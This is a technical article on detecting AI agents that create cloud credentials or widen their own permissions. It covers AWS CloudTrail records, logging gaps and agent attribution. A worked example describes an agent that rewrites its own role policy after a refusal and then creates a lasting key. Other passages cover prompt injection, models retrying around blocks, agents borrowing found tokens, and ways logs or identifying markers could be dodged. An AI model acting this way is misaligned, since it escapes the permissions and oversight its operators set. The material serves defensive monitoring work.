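# Monitoring credential creation and privilege escalation by AI agents in cloud identity systems

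## Cloud identities, credentials and why an agent would create or widen them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools that read files, run commands and send requests to other systems. Companies increasingly connect such agents to their cloud accounts, which hold the rented servers, storage and databases that their software runs on. An agent with that access can make a new key, set up a new identity or edit the rules that limit its own permissions, and the access it gains may outlast its task by months. Security teams watch for these changes by reading the cloud provider's audit log, which records requests to its services, and by listing the identities and keys that exist.

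Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that nobody granted. CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, named it among the risks of agentic AI in joint guidance released in May with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Human intruders have long used the same techniques, but companies install agents themselves and give them valid access. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (Amazon Web Services), also points out that nobody can tell from an agent's code which requests it will send.

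### How a provider decides whether to allow a request

Almost everything that happens in a cloud account starts as a request to the provider to perform an action on a resource, whether it comes from a person using the web console, a nightly script or an AI agent. In AWS, a service called Identity and Access Management (IAM) handles each request in two steps, according to AWS's *How IAM works*. It first authenticates the sender by checking a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity. Then it looks up the policies that apply and authorizes or refuses the request.

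The sender of a request is called the principal. It can be a user, which has its own name and credentials, or a session under a role. A role is a set of permissions that a principal takes on ("assumes", in AWS's vocabulary) for a limited time. A policy is a document that allows or denies specific actions on specific resources.

Programs need identities, just as people do. Google Cloud calls a program's identity a service account, Microsoft Entra (Microsoft's identity system) uses application registrations, and AWS customers use a role or, less safely, a user. These are all called non-human identities. *Non-human identities*, a help page from Okta, which sells identity software, also applies the term to keys and tokens. But it is useful to distinguish an identity from its credentials, because deleting a key does not delete the identity, and anyone with the right permission can issue it another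 key.

IAM denies a request unless a policy on the principal or the resource allows it. Some other kinds of policy only set limits: a permission boundary limits what one identity can do, a session policy limits a single session, and a service control policy limits whole accounts. Where any of these exists, it must also allow the request. An explicit "deny" in any policy overrides every "allow".

IAM handles a request to create a user, create a key or rewrite a policy like any other request, and allows it if the policies permit it. A principal that is allowed to edit its own policies can therefore, in effect, give itself any permission within the limits set by permissions boundaries and account-wide policies.

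### Keys that last and tokens that expire

An AWS access key belongs to a user and consists of an identifier and a secret. It is a long-lived credential with no expiry date, so it works until someone revokes it. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, a separate service generates short-lived tokens on request, and each lasts from a few minutes to several hours. Roles use only these tokens. AWS strongly recommends temporary credentials because nobody has to store a permanent secret in a program or remember to revoke it later.

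A copied token usually stops working by the next day, while a copied key may still work a year later. But the identity behind a token doesn't expire with it, so the holder can request a new token before the old one runs out, for as long as it keeps permission to do so. An agent that creates a new role that it can assume therefore has lasting access without creating a long-lived key.

### How agents get into a cloud account

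Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code or AWS's Kiro run on a developer's machine and use the developer's credentials. They usually do this through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent over the Model Context Protocol. The developer names a credential profile in the server's configuration file, and the agent's requests then use that profile's identity. An assistant that can open a shell can also run AWS's command-line program directly with the same credentials.

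A hosted agent runs under an execution role that the company chooses when it sets the agent up. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, that role's permissions apply to everything the agent does. To give one tool narrower access, a team has to write code that assumes a role with a session policy attached.

AWS warns about agents that borrow developers' credentials. Developers often have broad permissions because the people who granted them relied on human judgment. For example, a developer with full rights over the company's storage recognizes production data and thinks before deleting it. An agent using those credentials has the same permissions without that judgment, and it can send thousands of requests within seconds. AWS advises assuming that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, whatever its designers intended.

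Convenience, however, encourages broader permissions. AWS's set-up instructions for the preview version of its MCP server told users with an administrator role to skip the permissions step. That advice is reasonable in that an administrator presumably has those permissions already, but the agent then runs as administrator. Execution roles are easier to control because the company chooses them centrally. They still tend to accumulate permissions, since developers add more as an agent gains tools and often leave unused ones in place.

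### The acts that monitoring has to catch

An agent can create a credential. In AWS the typical request is CreateAccessKey, which issues a key for a user who already exists.

An agent can also create an identity with CreateUser or CreateRole. A new user is harmless until further requests give it a key and permissions. A new role doesn't need a key. Its trust policy names the principals that may assume it, which can include principals in someone else's account.

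An agent can also widen permissions. PutRolePolicy writes a new policy into a role, and AttachUserPolicy gives a user an existing one. AddUserToGroup is less conspicuous because it gives a user all of a group's permissions without changing any policy. A single request can both create a credential and escalate privileges, as when an agent makes a key for a user who has more permissions than the agent does.

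The use of an existing credential is the hardest act to detect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. If an agent finds a working key this way, it doesn't need to create or edit anything, and the audit log attributes its requests to the key's owner, who is allowed to make them.

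### A deployment agent and its possible reasons

Consider a company that hosts an agent to release new versions of its web shop. The agent's execution role, deploy-agent, can update the shop's servers. It can also manage users and policies in IAM, because an engineer once needed that for a migration and never took it away. During a release the agent tries to read a settings file in a storage bucket called release-config. No policy allows this, and AWS refuses. The agent then sends a PutRolePolicy request that adds this statement to its own role:

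```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::release-config/*"
}
```

The agent retries the read, and it succeeds. The agent then calls CreateAccessKey for build-user, a user set up years ago, and stores the key for the next release.

The edit works because, under AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*, an "allow" on either the principal or the resource is enough. It would have failed if the bucket's policy had contained an explicit "deny" for the role, or if a permission boundary on the role had left out the bucket. It would also have failed on its own if the bucket had been in another account, because both sides must then allow the request.

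The key is the more lasting problem because it still works after the role's tokens expire, which takes hours at most, and even if an engineer notices the new statement and deletes it. The key carries build-user's permissions, and requests made with it appear under build-user's name. AWS returns the secret half only once, in its reply to the request that created the key, so afterwards the secret exists only where the agent has put it.

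The most ordinary explanation is that somebody asked for these changes. The *AWS IAM MCP Server*, a tool server from AWS's open-source arm, AWS Labs, lets an assistant create users, roles and access keys and rewrite role policies on request. The permissions AWS Labs lists for it cover about forty IAM actions on every resource in the account. It has a read-only mode, which the user must switch on. An engineer may have told the deployment agent to fix its own access and create a key for build-user. The agent may also have misread a narrower instruction. Anthropic counts honest mistakes of this sort, such as taking a shared resource for a test one, among the causes of dangerous actions.

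A more worrying possibility is that the agent was working around the refusal. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in, whereas a model built for long tasks often kept trying. A refusal, an edit and a retry in quick succession fit this pattern, but an agent following an engineer's instruction could produce the same sequence.

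An attacker may also cause an agent to create or widen credentials. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent reads as part of its work, and *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems* (Vakulov, 2026) mentions help desk tickets, code comments and emails as hiding places. An attacker who gets the agent to create a key and send it to them doesn't need to steal a password first. AWS adds that a tampered MCP server can send requests with the agent's credentials, in which case the language model may not have chosen the action at all.

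Finally, the agent may have pursued a goal wider than its task. It was supposed to release one version, but it made the key so that no later release would stall. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an everyday Australian case in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither change. Anthropic's list also includes a misaligned model, which follows a goal of its own, although the company wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

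Whichever reason applies, AWS receives the same PutRolePolicy or CreateAccessKey request from the same role. According to AWS, a request contains the action, the resource, the principal and circumstances such as the network address and time. It has no field for a purpose. An entry in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, therefore reliably shows that an act took place, but it is poor evidence of why. Investigators have to look for the reason elsewhere, such as in an engineer's ticket, the transcript of the agent's session or the document the agent had just read.

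The new key would justify an alert in every case, but the follow-up depends on why the agent created it. If an authorized engineer asked for the key, the alert is a false alarm. If the agent was working around a refusal or exceeding its task, the team has to delete the key and cut back the role. If the agent was following planted instructions, the team has to look for the intruder and for any other agents that may have read the same text.

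### Watching events and checking states

Event monitoring covers what a principal has just done. A detection rule scans the audit log and raises an alarm when certain requests appear. AWS recommends such alarms for permission changes by agents. In the example, such a rule would report the policy edit and the new key, with the role's name and the time of each.

State monitoring lists the current users, roles, keys and policies in an account and compares them with what should be there. Okta says its product does this continuously, showing the dates each key was created, last rotated (replaced with a new one) and expires, and flagging unused keys and service accounts with excessive privileges. Many checks are far less frequent. AWS advises companies to review agent roles every quarter, so a key created the day after a review can work for about three months before anyone looks at it.

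Log-based alarms and state checks miss different changes. An alarm that nobody answered on the day is easily lost, and a rule written in June does not by itself find a key created in March. A state check would still find the extra key on build-user, regardless of its age or who created it. But if the deployment agent had deleted its added statement right after reading the file, the role would look unchanged at the next review, and only the log would show that its permissions had changed twice within a few minutes.

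Both methods work poorly if the agent finds build-user's old key in a configuration file instead of creating a new one. The inventory doesn't change, and the log contains no CreateAccessKey or PutRolePolicy event. At most, the log records build-user opening a file it has permission to open.

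## What cloud audit logs record, and how soon

Even that entry would normally be missing, because CloudTrail does not record most reads of files in a company's storage by default. It does record changes to the account itself, including new keys, so it would record deploy-agent creating a key for build-user. That record would have much the same fields as any other CloudTrail record.

### A CreateAccessKey record, field by field

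CloudTrail describes each request in a block of named fields. Without the less important ones, the record of the agent's call would look like this:

```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/deploy-agent/release-52",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE1",
    "sessionContext": {
      "attributes": {
        "creationDate": "2026-09-14T09:02:11Z",
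        "mfaAuthenticated": "false"
      }
    }
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-09-14T09:17:45Z",
  "eventSource": "iam.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "CreateAccessKey",
  "awsRegion": "us-east-1",
  "sourceIPAddress": "192.0.2.44",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2.32.0",
  "requestParameters": { "userName": "build-user" },
  "responseElements": {
    "accessKey": {
      "userName": "build-user",
      "accessKeyId": "AKIAEXAMPLE2",
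      "status": "Active"
    }
  },
  "readOnly": false,
  "eventCategory": "Management"
}
```

The `userIdentity` field identifies the principal and the credential it used. The type `AssumedRole` means the request came from a session under a role. If someone had signed the request with build-user's own key, the type would be `IAMUser`, as in the examples on AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post. The `arn` value ends with the role, `deploy-agent`, and `release-52`, a session name chosen by the program that started the session. The access key ID begins with `ASIA`, the prefix for temporary credentials, rather than `AKIA`, the prefix for long-lived keys. The session was about fifteen minutes old when the agent created the key.

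In a CloudTrail record, `eventName` is the action and `eventSource` is the service that received the request. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines `eventTime` as the time AWS completed the request, according to the clock of the AWS machine that handled it.

`requestParameters` contains what the caller asked for. Its `userName` is the user who receives the key, whom an analyst can easily mistake for the caller. detection.fyi's *AWS IAM User Created Access Keys For Another User*, a published detection rule, flags events where the two differ. A user who omits `userName` gets a key for itself. A role can't own access keys, so an agent running under a role always has to name a user.

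`responseElements` contains AWS's reply, and CloudTrail fills it in mainly for requests that change something. The new key's identifier is probably the most useful value in the record for an investigator, because it also appears in the `userIdentity` of every later request signed with that key. The record omits the secret half of the key, so reading the log does not give anyone a working credential.

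`sourceIPAddress` gives the network address the request came from, and `userAgent` identifies the software that sent it. The software sets its own `userAgent` value and can put anything there. These fields sometimes help identify an agent's request, but in this record they show only that a person or a program used AWS's command-line tool.

The record has no `errorCode`, so the call succeeded. If IAM had refused it, `errorCode` would be `AccessDenied`, an `errorMessage` would describe the missing permission, and `responseElements` would be empty. Refusals are worth collecting because they show what an agent tried to do. A search for `errorCode` alone doesn't find all of them because, according to AWS, some services put their error information in `responseElements` instead.

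### What the record leaves out

CloudTrail starts where the request reaches AWS, so the record contains neither the engineer's prompt nor the agent's reasoning or purpose.

CloudTrail records slightly more for AWS's managed MCP servers, which AWS runs for customers. When an agent calls a tool on the AWS MCP Server, CloudTrail can write a second record, named CallTool, for that call. In AWS's sample, this record includes an exact copy of the parameters the agent sent, but these still contain only the command. In a comparable sample from the managed server for Amazon's SageMaker Unified Studio, asterisks replace the tool's arguments.

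A session transcript may show an agent's reasoning, but hosting services and coding assistants store transcripts separately from CloudTrail, and an agent that can write to its own transcript may be able to falsify it. A CloudTrail record is harder for the agent to falsify because AWS writes it, and the agent controls only the values it supplies, such as the session name.

### Management events and data events

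A management event is a request that concerns an account's configuration, such as creating a user, issuing a key, rewriting a policy or assuming a role. A data event is an operation on a resource's contents. AWS re:Post's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* gives reading or deleting a stored file (GetObject, DeleteObject) and changing an item in a database table as examples, and says that trails don't log data events by default. Customers have to turn on this logging and pay by volume, which quickly becomes expensive for a company that reads its storage millions of times a day.

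In the deployment example, the agent's refused read of the settings file and its successful retry are both data events. An investigator reading the default log would find the policy edit and the new key but not the refusal that came before them, and so would miss the sequence that suggests a workaround. Logging data events for the few buckets that hold settings and secrets would capture that sequence at a modest cost.

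Managed MCP servers make it less certain which event class a call belongs to. According to AWS, the AWS MCP Server has a tool that can run any AWS operation, which would include CreateAccessKey if the agent's credentials allow it. In 2026 AWS wrote that CloudTrail classifies the calls these servers pass on to other services as data events, and that customers must enable data event logging to capture them. Taken literally, this means an agent could create a key through the managed server without the call appearing in the default log.

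The record AWS published with this statement doesn't help settle the question, because it shows a GetObject call, which is a data event no matter who sends it.

Other AWS documents suggest that changes keep their usual event class. The SageMaker page has a record of AddJobFlowSteps, a request that adds work to a data-processing cluster. The record lists the MCP server as the sender, and AWS labels the request a management event. This is good evidence that passing through a managed server doesn't turn every change into a data event. It is weaker evidence about the AWS MCP Server, because tool calls appear as data events in that server's sample record but as management events in SageMaker's.

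AWS's *CloudTrail*, a workshop by AWS staff, is closer to the case. Participants ask an agent to find the server launches and security-group changes (edits to firewall rules) that it made earlier through the MCP Server. The agent searches CloudTrail's event history, which contains no data events, so the exercise only works if those actions are logged as management events. The workshop describes what participants should find but doesn't show an actual record. In the user guide for the Agent Toolkit, the package that includes the server, AWS (2026) states that CloudTrail logs all API calls but doesn't specify their event class there.

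None of these documents shows CreateAccessKey, PutRolePolicy or any other identity change passing through a managed server. These calls probably remain management events, but the documents don't confirm it, so a company that relies on the default log shouldn't assume it. The company can test this in a few minutes by having an agent create a key for an unused test user through the managed server, looking for the call in event history, and then deleting the key.

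This doubt applies only to managed servers. When an agent runs AWS's command-line program in a shell, its requests go directly to AWS, and CloudTrail records its CreateAccessKey call as a management event, as it would for any other caller. When an agent reaches its tools through a gateway on Bedrock AgentCore, there is another event, InvokeGateway. AWS classes it as a data event, so teams that want to see which tools an agent called have to enable logging for it first.

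### From the request to an analyst

A record can reach an analyst by several routes, and they differ in speed and in what they carry.

Event history needs no setup. AWS describes it as a free, immutable record of the past 90 days of management events in one Region (a geographic area where AWS groups its data centres). That is slightly too short for the quarterly reviews AWS recommends, because a quarter can last 92 days. If an agent creates a key the day after one review, the record may disappear from event history just before the next.

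IAM is a global service and delivers its events only to us-east-1, the Northern Virginia Region, according to AWS re:Post's *Why doesn't my EventBridge rule work in Regions other than the one...*. A company that runs everything in Frankfurt will therefore find no CreateAccessKey records in its Frankfurt event history. The service that issues temporary credentials can record events in other Regions. AWS's sample records of principals assuming roles list us-east-2, the Ohio Region. A role's creation and its first use may therefore be recorded in different Regions.

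To keep records longer than 90 days, a company needs a trail, which is a standing instruction to copy records into a storage bucket. Trails made in the web console cover all Regions. The command-line program can also make a single-Region trail, which can miss identity events if it is outside Virginia. The files stay in the bucket indefinitely unless the company sets a rule to delete them, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*.

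CloudTrail delivers logs to storage an average of about five minutes after a request, according to AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files*, which adds that this time is not guaranteed. Older sources often give fifteen minutes. Tracebit, a security vendor, traces the newer figure to a March 2023 change in AWS's documentation, although the FAQ for AWS's Chinese Regions still gives the old one. Individual records can take longer than the average. One customer on AWS re:Post reported waiting 10 to 15 minutes for records of failed sign-ins.

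Records may also arrive out of order. AWS warns that log files have no particular sequence, so showing that a refusal came before a policy edit requires sorting the records by `eventTime`. CloudTrail sometimes delivers a record late or corrects it afterwards, and then adds an `addendum` field with the reason, which may be a delivery delay, a missing or wrong value, or, very rarely, an outage.

The event bus, Amazon EventBridge, is faster. It passes records to rules that can send a message or start a program, but only if a trail is currently logging. AWS's *CloudTrail supported services and integrations* calls this stream near real-time but gives no figure in minutes or seconds. Events for new keys go to the Virginia Region here too, which causes more trouble than in event history because a rule only receives events from its own Region. If the Frankfurt company puts its alarm for new keys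 in Frankfurt, the alarm will never go off, and the company will get no message explaining why.

By default, rules skip read-only management events, according to AWS. CloudTrail marks AssumeRole, the request a principal makes to take on a role, as read-only. In samples from AWS, it also marks as read-only the records of an agent obtaining an OAuth token for the AWS MCP Server. A default rule would therefore catch the creation of a role but probably miss the agent starting to use it. Customers can choose a rule setting that includes read-only events, but they will then receive many more events.

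Most security teams read CloudTrail in a search system that collects logs from many sources and runs detection rules at intervals, which adds further delay. If the agent creates its key at 09:17, the record reaches storage at 09:23 and the next search runs at 09:28, an analyst could see an alert eleven minutes after the key was created. The agent could have used the key within seconds. Scheduled searches can also miss late records. The rule on detection.fyi covers the last six minutes each time it runs, so it has to select records by arrival time. If it selected them by `eventTime`, every search would miss a record that took ten minutes to arrive.

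### Google Cloud and Microsoft Entra

Google and Microsoft also record new credentials by default. They differ mainly in how long they keep the records and in what else a customer has to switch on.

| | AWS CloudTrail | Google Cloud Audit Logs | Microsoft Entra logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Management events | Admin Activity logs | Audit logs and sign-in logs |
| Off by default | Data events | Data Access logs for most services | Microsoft Graph activity logs |
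| Kept without further set-up | 90 days | 400 days for Admin Activity | 7 days on the free tier, 30 days with a P1 or P2 licence |
| Costs extra | Data events, storage of a trail's files | Data Access logs above a free allowance, longer storage | The licence, export and storage |

Google's default logging is the most useful for investigating new keys. Admin Activity logs record the creation of service accounts and their keys, and customers cannot turn these logs off or shorten their 400-day retention. However, when a principal requests a short-lived token to act as a service account, Google records the request only in Data Access logs, which are off by default for the service that handles it. AWS records the nearest equivalent, AssumeRole, by default. Once enabled, Data Access logs are kept for 30 days unless the customer pays for longer retention.

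Microsoft keeps records for the shortest time. If a company on Entra's free tier finds a suspicious secret on an application registration two weeks after it was added, the company will have no audit record of who added it unless it was already exporting the logs. But Entra's sign-in logs have an advantage over CloudTrail because they record the first use of a new secret as a separate entry, even if nobody logs what the program does next. A program must first exchange the secret for a token, and Entra records that exchange as a sign-in by the application. In AWS, a program signs each request directly with its access key, so there is no separate sign-in to record.

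Microsoft also divides its records between systems. If an agent adds a secret to an application, Entra's audit log records it. If the agent gives itself a role over servers or storage in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, the Azure activity log records it, and Microsoft keeps that entry for 90 days. A team has to collect both logs to follow an agent from a new credential to the access it gained.

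### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent with administrator permissions can stop or delete a trail, remove log files from the bucket, or set a rule that makes them expire early. It could do so without intending to hide anything. For example, an agent told to cut storage costs might well delete old log files as waste.

Event history offers some protection because nobody can edit it, and stopping a trail appears there as a management event. It doesn't cover data events or anything older than 90 days. If the trail's bucket becomes unreachable, for example because an agent broke its permissions, CloudTrail retries delivery of the log files for 30 days, according to AWS's *View your log files*.

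It is safer to send the files to a separate AWS account used only for logs, where no agent has a role. A company with many accounts can set up one trail for all of them from its central management account, and principals in the other accounts then can't stop or change it. Amazon's storage service can also lock files for a fixed period so not even an administrator can delete them. Each of these measures fails if the agent runs in the central account or can take on a role there, so the roles that give access to that account need as much scrutiny as the logs.

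CloudTrail can also show whether somebody altered a log file after delivery. With integrity validation on, it computes a hash of each log file, a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the file changes. Every hour it lists the latest hashes in a digest file and signs the digest with a private key that only AWS has. Each digest also contains the hash of the previous one.

Validation happens only when someone runs a command that recomputes the hashes, compares them with the digests and verifies AWS's signatures. If an agent had removed its CreateAccessKey record from a file, the hash would no longer match, and if it had deleted the whole file, the digest would still list it. The agent couldn't forge a new digest without AWS's private key. But validation can't recover missing records, and it has nothing to compare for the hours when the trail was off.

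### Acts that leave no record

Even a well-protected audit log does not record acts that involve no request to AWS, such as finding an old key on a developer's laptop, pasting a secret into a chat, or copying it to another machine.

CloudTrail doesn't log every request that reaches AWS. It logs all authenticated requests to IAM and to the service that issues temporary credentials, but AWS says it may leave out unauthenticated requests that are too malformed to count as legitimate. If AWS refuses an attempt from one account to take on a role in another, CloudTrail also doesn't log the refusal in the account that owns the role. When an agent tries one role after another in a partner company's account, the partner therefore sees only the attempts that succeed.

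## Telling an agent's actions from a person's in the logs

When AWS logs a request, it takes the principal from the credential that signed the request. This identifies deploy-agent well enough because the agent has its own role. But a coding assistant on a laptop usually signs with the credentials of the developer using it, so its requests appear in CloudTrail under the developer's name.

### The deployment example with a borrowed role

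Suppose the company had no hosted agent, and an engineer called Maria ran the release with a coding assistant on her laptop. She works under a role called DeveloperRole. The assistant opens a shell and uses AWS's command-line program to create the key for build-user. The shortened record looks like this:

```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/DeveloperRole/maria",
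    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE3"
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-09-14T09:17:45Z",
  "eventName": "CreateAccessKey",
  "sourceIPAddress": "192.0.2.44",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2.32.0 prompt/off command/iam.create-access-key",
  "requestParameters": { "userName": "build-user" }
}
```

An analyst can conclude that someone or something using the credentials of Maria's session created the key, from this address at this time. The record would look the same if Maria had typed the command herself, so to find out whether she or the assistant ran it, the analyst has to ask her or read the assistant's transcript, if it is still on the laptop.

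Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that borrowed credentials destroy attribution, the ability to tell who did something. Company directories track people as they join, change jobs and leave. An agent may exist for only one task, so companies tend to skip registering it and lend it a person's credentials or a service account. If it uses a person's credentials, its actions appear under that person's identity in every log that records them. That person could be blamed for a key they never wanted, and a dishonest engineer could blame the agent for their own actions.

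Both authors work for Aurite AI, which is building a product to control agents, and they report no measured results. The lack of measurements matters little, since their argument follows from how authentication works. The argument does not hold for every log, because AWS marks requests that pass through its managed MCP servers even if they use a developer's credentials. It does hold for the command that Maria's assistant ran in a shell.

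### A separate role for each agent

The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own role. AWS takes the role's name from a credential it has verified, so an agent can't sign with one role and appear under another. AWS advises companies to tag these roles, for example with `Usage` set to `Agent`, so a security team can list them and find the ones without a permission boundary.

The role name is weaker evidence of who acted when more than one person or agent can assume the role. If engineers also use deploy-agent to repair failed releases, one of them may have made the key. A company can rule this out by writing the role's trust policy so that only the hosting service can assume it. But if three agents share the role, the name still doesn't show which of them acted.

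On a laptop, Maria decides whether her MCP server uses the agent's role or her own. Even if she picks the agent's role, the setting applies only to the MCP server, and a shell that the assistant opens would normally use her default credentials. To cover both, she would have to start the assistant in an environment that contains only the agent's credentials.

### Session names and session tags

Besides naming its session, a program that assumes a role can attach tags, which are short labels with a key and a value. AWS suggests tags such as `AccessType` set to `AI`. Now return to the hosted agent, and suppose the program that starts release 52 follows this advice:

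```
{
  "eventName": "AssumeRole",
  "eventTime": "2026-09-14T09:02:11Z",
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/deploy-agent",
    "roleSessionName": "release-52",
    "principalTags": {
      "AccessType": "AI",
      "MCPServer": "release-tools"
    }
  },
  "responseElements": {
    "credentials": { "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE1" }
  }
}
```

Fifteen minutes later, CloudTrail records the CreateAccessKey request from deploy-agent in session release-52, signed with `ASIAEXAMPLE1`. The tags are in the AssumeRole record, so the analyst has to match the two records. The temporary key's identifier is a safer match than the session name, which AWS suggests using, because two sessions can have the same name.

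The analyst now knows that the key came from the session for release 52, under the agent's role. If only the hosting program can assume that role, no engineer created the key by hand under their own login. An engineer may still have told the agent to create it, or an intruder may have copied the session's credentials, which an unfamiliar network address might reveal.

The tags are only as reliable as the program that sets them. AWS warns that a company using them has to trust that nobody has modified its MCP server's code. An agent that can run code and assume roles could omit the `AI` tag or give its session a person's name, such as "maria". A trust policy can reject sessions without the required tag, but it can't check whether the tag's value is true. MCP servers that companies install themselves don't add these tags automatically, so the company has to change the code to add them.

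Session tags also disappear when the agent switches credentials. Once it uses build-user's new key, its records show an ordinary user with no role session, so nothing in them suggests an agent. Investigators can then trace the activity to release 52 only by matching the key's identifier to the record of the key's creation, if the company has kept that record.

### The mark AWS adds to MCP requests

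AWS's managed MCP servers mark the requests they pass on with two context keys, which are facts about a request that a policy can test. According to AWS, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for a request through any of these servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name. AWS adds both keys inside its own service, so the caller can't forge them and customers don't have to configure anything.

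If Maria's assistant had created the key through the AWS MCP Server, the record would still show DeveloperRole and her session, but it would also have an `invokedBy` field with the value `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. Her own commands would lack that field, so an analyst could use it to tell the assistant's call from hers if the log contained the call. Whether it would is uncertain, because AWS's documents conflict on whether such calls count as data events.

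The same server name fills the `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent` fields, so this record no longer contains the address of Maria's laptop. The separate record of the tool call has its own address field and an MCP session identifier, which groups the calls from one connection. In a pair of AWS sample records for SageMaker Unified Studio, the resulting request's shared event ID matches the tool call's request ID. The values are placeholders, but they suggest that an analyst can match a tool call to the change it caused.

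AWS's sources differ on where else the mark appears. The AWS workshop tells participants to look for `CalledViaAWSMCP` in the `additionalEventData` field, but the sample record in AWS's security guidance doesn't include that field. A team writing a search should check both `additionalEventData` and `invokedBy` until it has seen records from its own account.

The mark shows which way a request came, and that is strong evidence that an agent sent it, though not of why.

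Since policies can test the context keys, a company can also give an agent fewer permissions than the person whose credentials it uses. AWS's own example stops agents from deleting stored files. The same method works for credentials:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["iam:CreateAccessKey", "iam:PutRolePolicy"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
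  }
}
```

With this statement in her role's policy, Maria could still create keys, but her assistant couldn't create them through a managed MCP server.

### Requests from a shell

The main limit of this method, which AWS acknowledges, is that requests from a shell, whether from the command-line program or a Python script, bypass the MCP server. These requests have no context keys, so the "deny" above doesn't apply to them. They also lack any tags that an MCP server would have attached.

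The policy could make attribution worse. Suppose Maria's assistant asks for a key through the MCP server and AWS refuses. OpenAI has described models that keep trying after a refusal, and such a model might then run the same command in a shell, where Maria's credentials allow it. The successful call would lack the marker that identifies an agent's actions in the log. It is therefore worth searching for a marked refusal followed within seconds by an unmarked success for the same action under the same role.

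Least privilege means giving a principal only the permissions its task requires. It works whether an agent uses a shell or an MCP server, because IAM checks every request. If the role can't create access keys, the agent can't create them through either route.

Maria may need this permission for her own work, and a permission boundary on DeveloperRole would restrict her as much as her assistant, so the assistant needs a narrower role of its own. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs require fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026). Limiting the assistant to Maria's permissions wouldn't have stopped it from creating the key, because she was allowed to create it.

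A company can also remove the agent's shell access, which AWS suggests for agents that should reach AWS only through MCP servers. This is practical for a hosted agent with a few fixed jobs, but much harder for a coding assistant, which needs a shell to build and test software.

### Sign-in sessions and traces on the laptop

Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, reports that since July 2026 agents have also been able to connect to the AWS MCP Server through OAuth. This protocol gives an application tokens instead of a password or key. AWS attaches an identifier for the sign-in session, `aws:SignInSessionArn`, to requests made with these tokens. An analyst can look up the session in the sign-in records and find which application received the token. The identifier is reliable because AWS sets it, but an application can renew its access for up to 12 hours without a new sign-in, so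 a single session may cover unrelated tasks.

User-agent strings, which the sender can fake, are weaker evidence but can be quite detailed. A sample in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* includes the command that ran, `cloudtrail.start-logging`, just as Maria's record includes `iam.create-access-key`, but neither shows who typed the command. If Maria's session suddenly switches from the command-line program to a Python library, the change gives an analyst little more than a reason to ask her about it.

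The developer's laptop may hold better clues, because coding assistants leave identifiers in environment variables, the settings a program passes to the commands it starts (Steele 2026, *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*). Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, for example, and OpenAI's Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`. Steele proposes that the company's identity provider, the service that signs its staff in, include this information in the token a developer's machine exchanges for AWS credentials. The token would then show whether it was issued for a person or an agent, and for which agent session. Trusted identity propagation, a recent AWS feature, can carry these details into CloudTrail.

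This would help with shell commands, which AWS's own mark doesn't cover, and an analyst could use the session identifier to find the right transcript. It relies on agents not hiding, as Steele acknowledges, and on the identity provider being able to verify what the laptop reports. An agent that cleared the variable before requesting credentials could pass for Maria. An agent is unlikely to do this by honest mistake, but an attacker controlling it through planted instructions would have a reason to.

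### Identities the platform can verify

Oswal and Cadeddu want to avoid relying on what an agent reports about itself. In their design, the platform checks properties of the running program that the agent can't choose, such as where it runs and under which service account, and issues a credential that lasts for minutes. The agent proves its identity with this credential each time it connects. If a system instead reads the caller's name from a header that the agent's own software fills in, the agent can in effect choose its own identity. Their design requires a helper program beside every agent to obtain and renew credentials, which they found to be the biggest obstacle to adoption.

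Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview in which AWS takes a similar approach, assigning each agent an identity using information from the service that runs it. CloudTrail can then distinguish agents that share a role, which a role name alone can't do. The preview covers AgentCore and Amazon's Kubernetes service, so it wouldn't help with Maria's laptop.

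ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that AWS announced IAM for Agents at its 2026 re:Invent conference, and that it is meant to give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* adds that agents are meant to use these identities instead of an employee's permissions. If companies adopt them widely, agents should borrow employees' credentials less often. But developers will still have their own credentials on their machines, and an assistant with shell access may still be able to use them.

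### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra and Google Cloud

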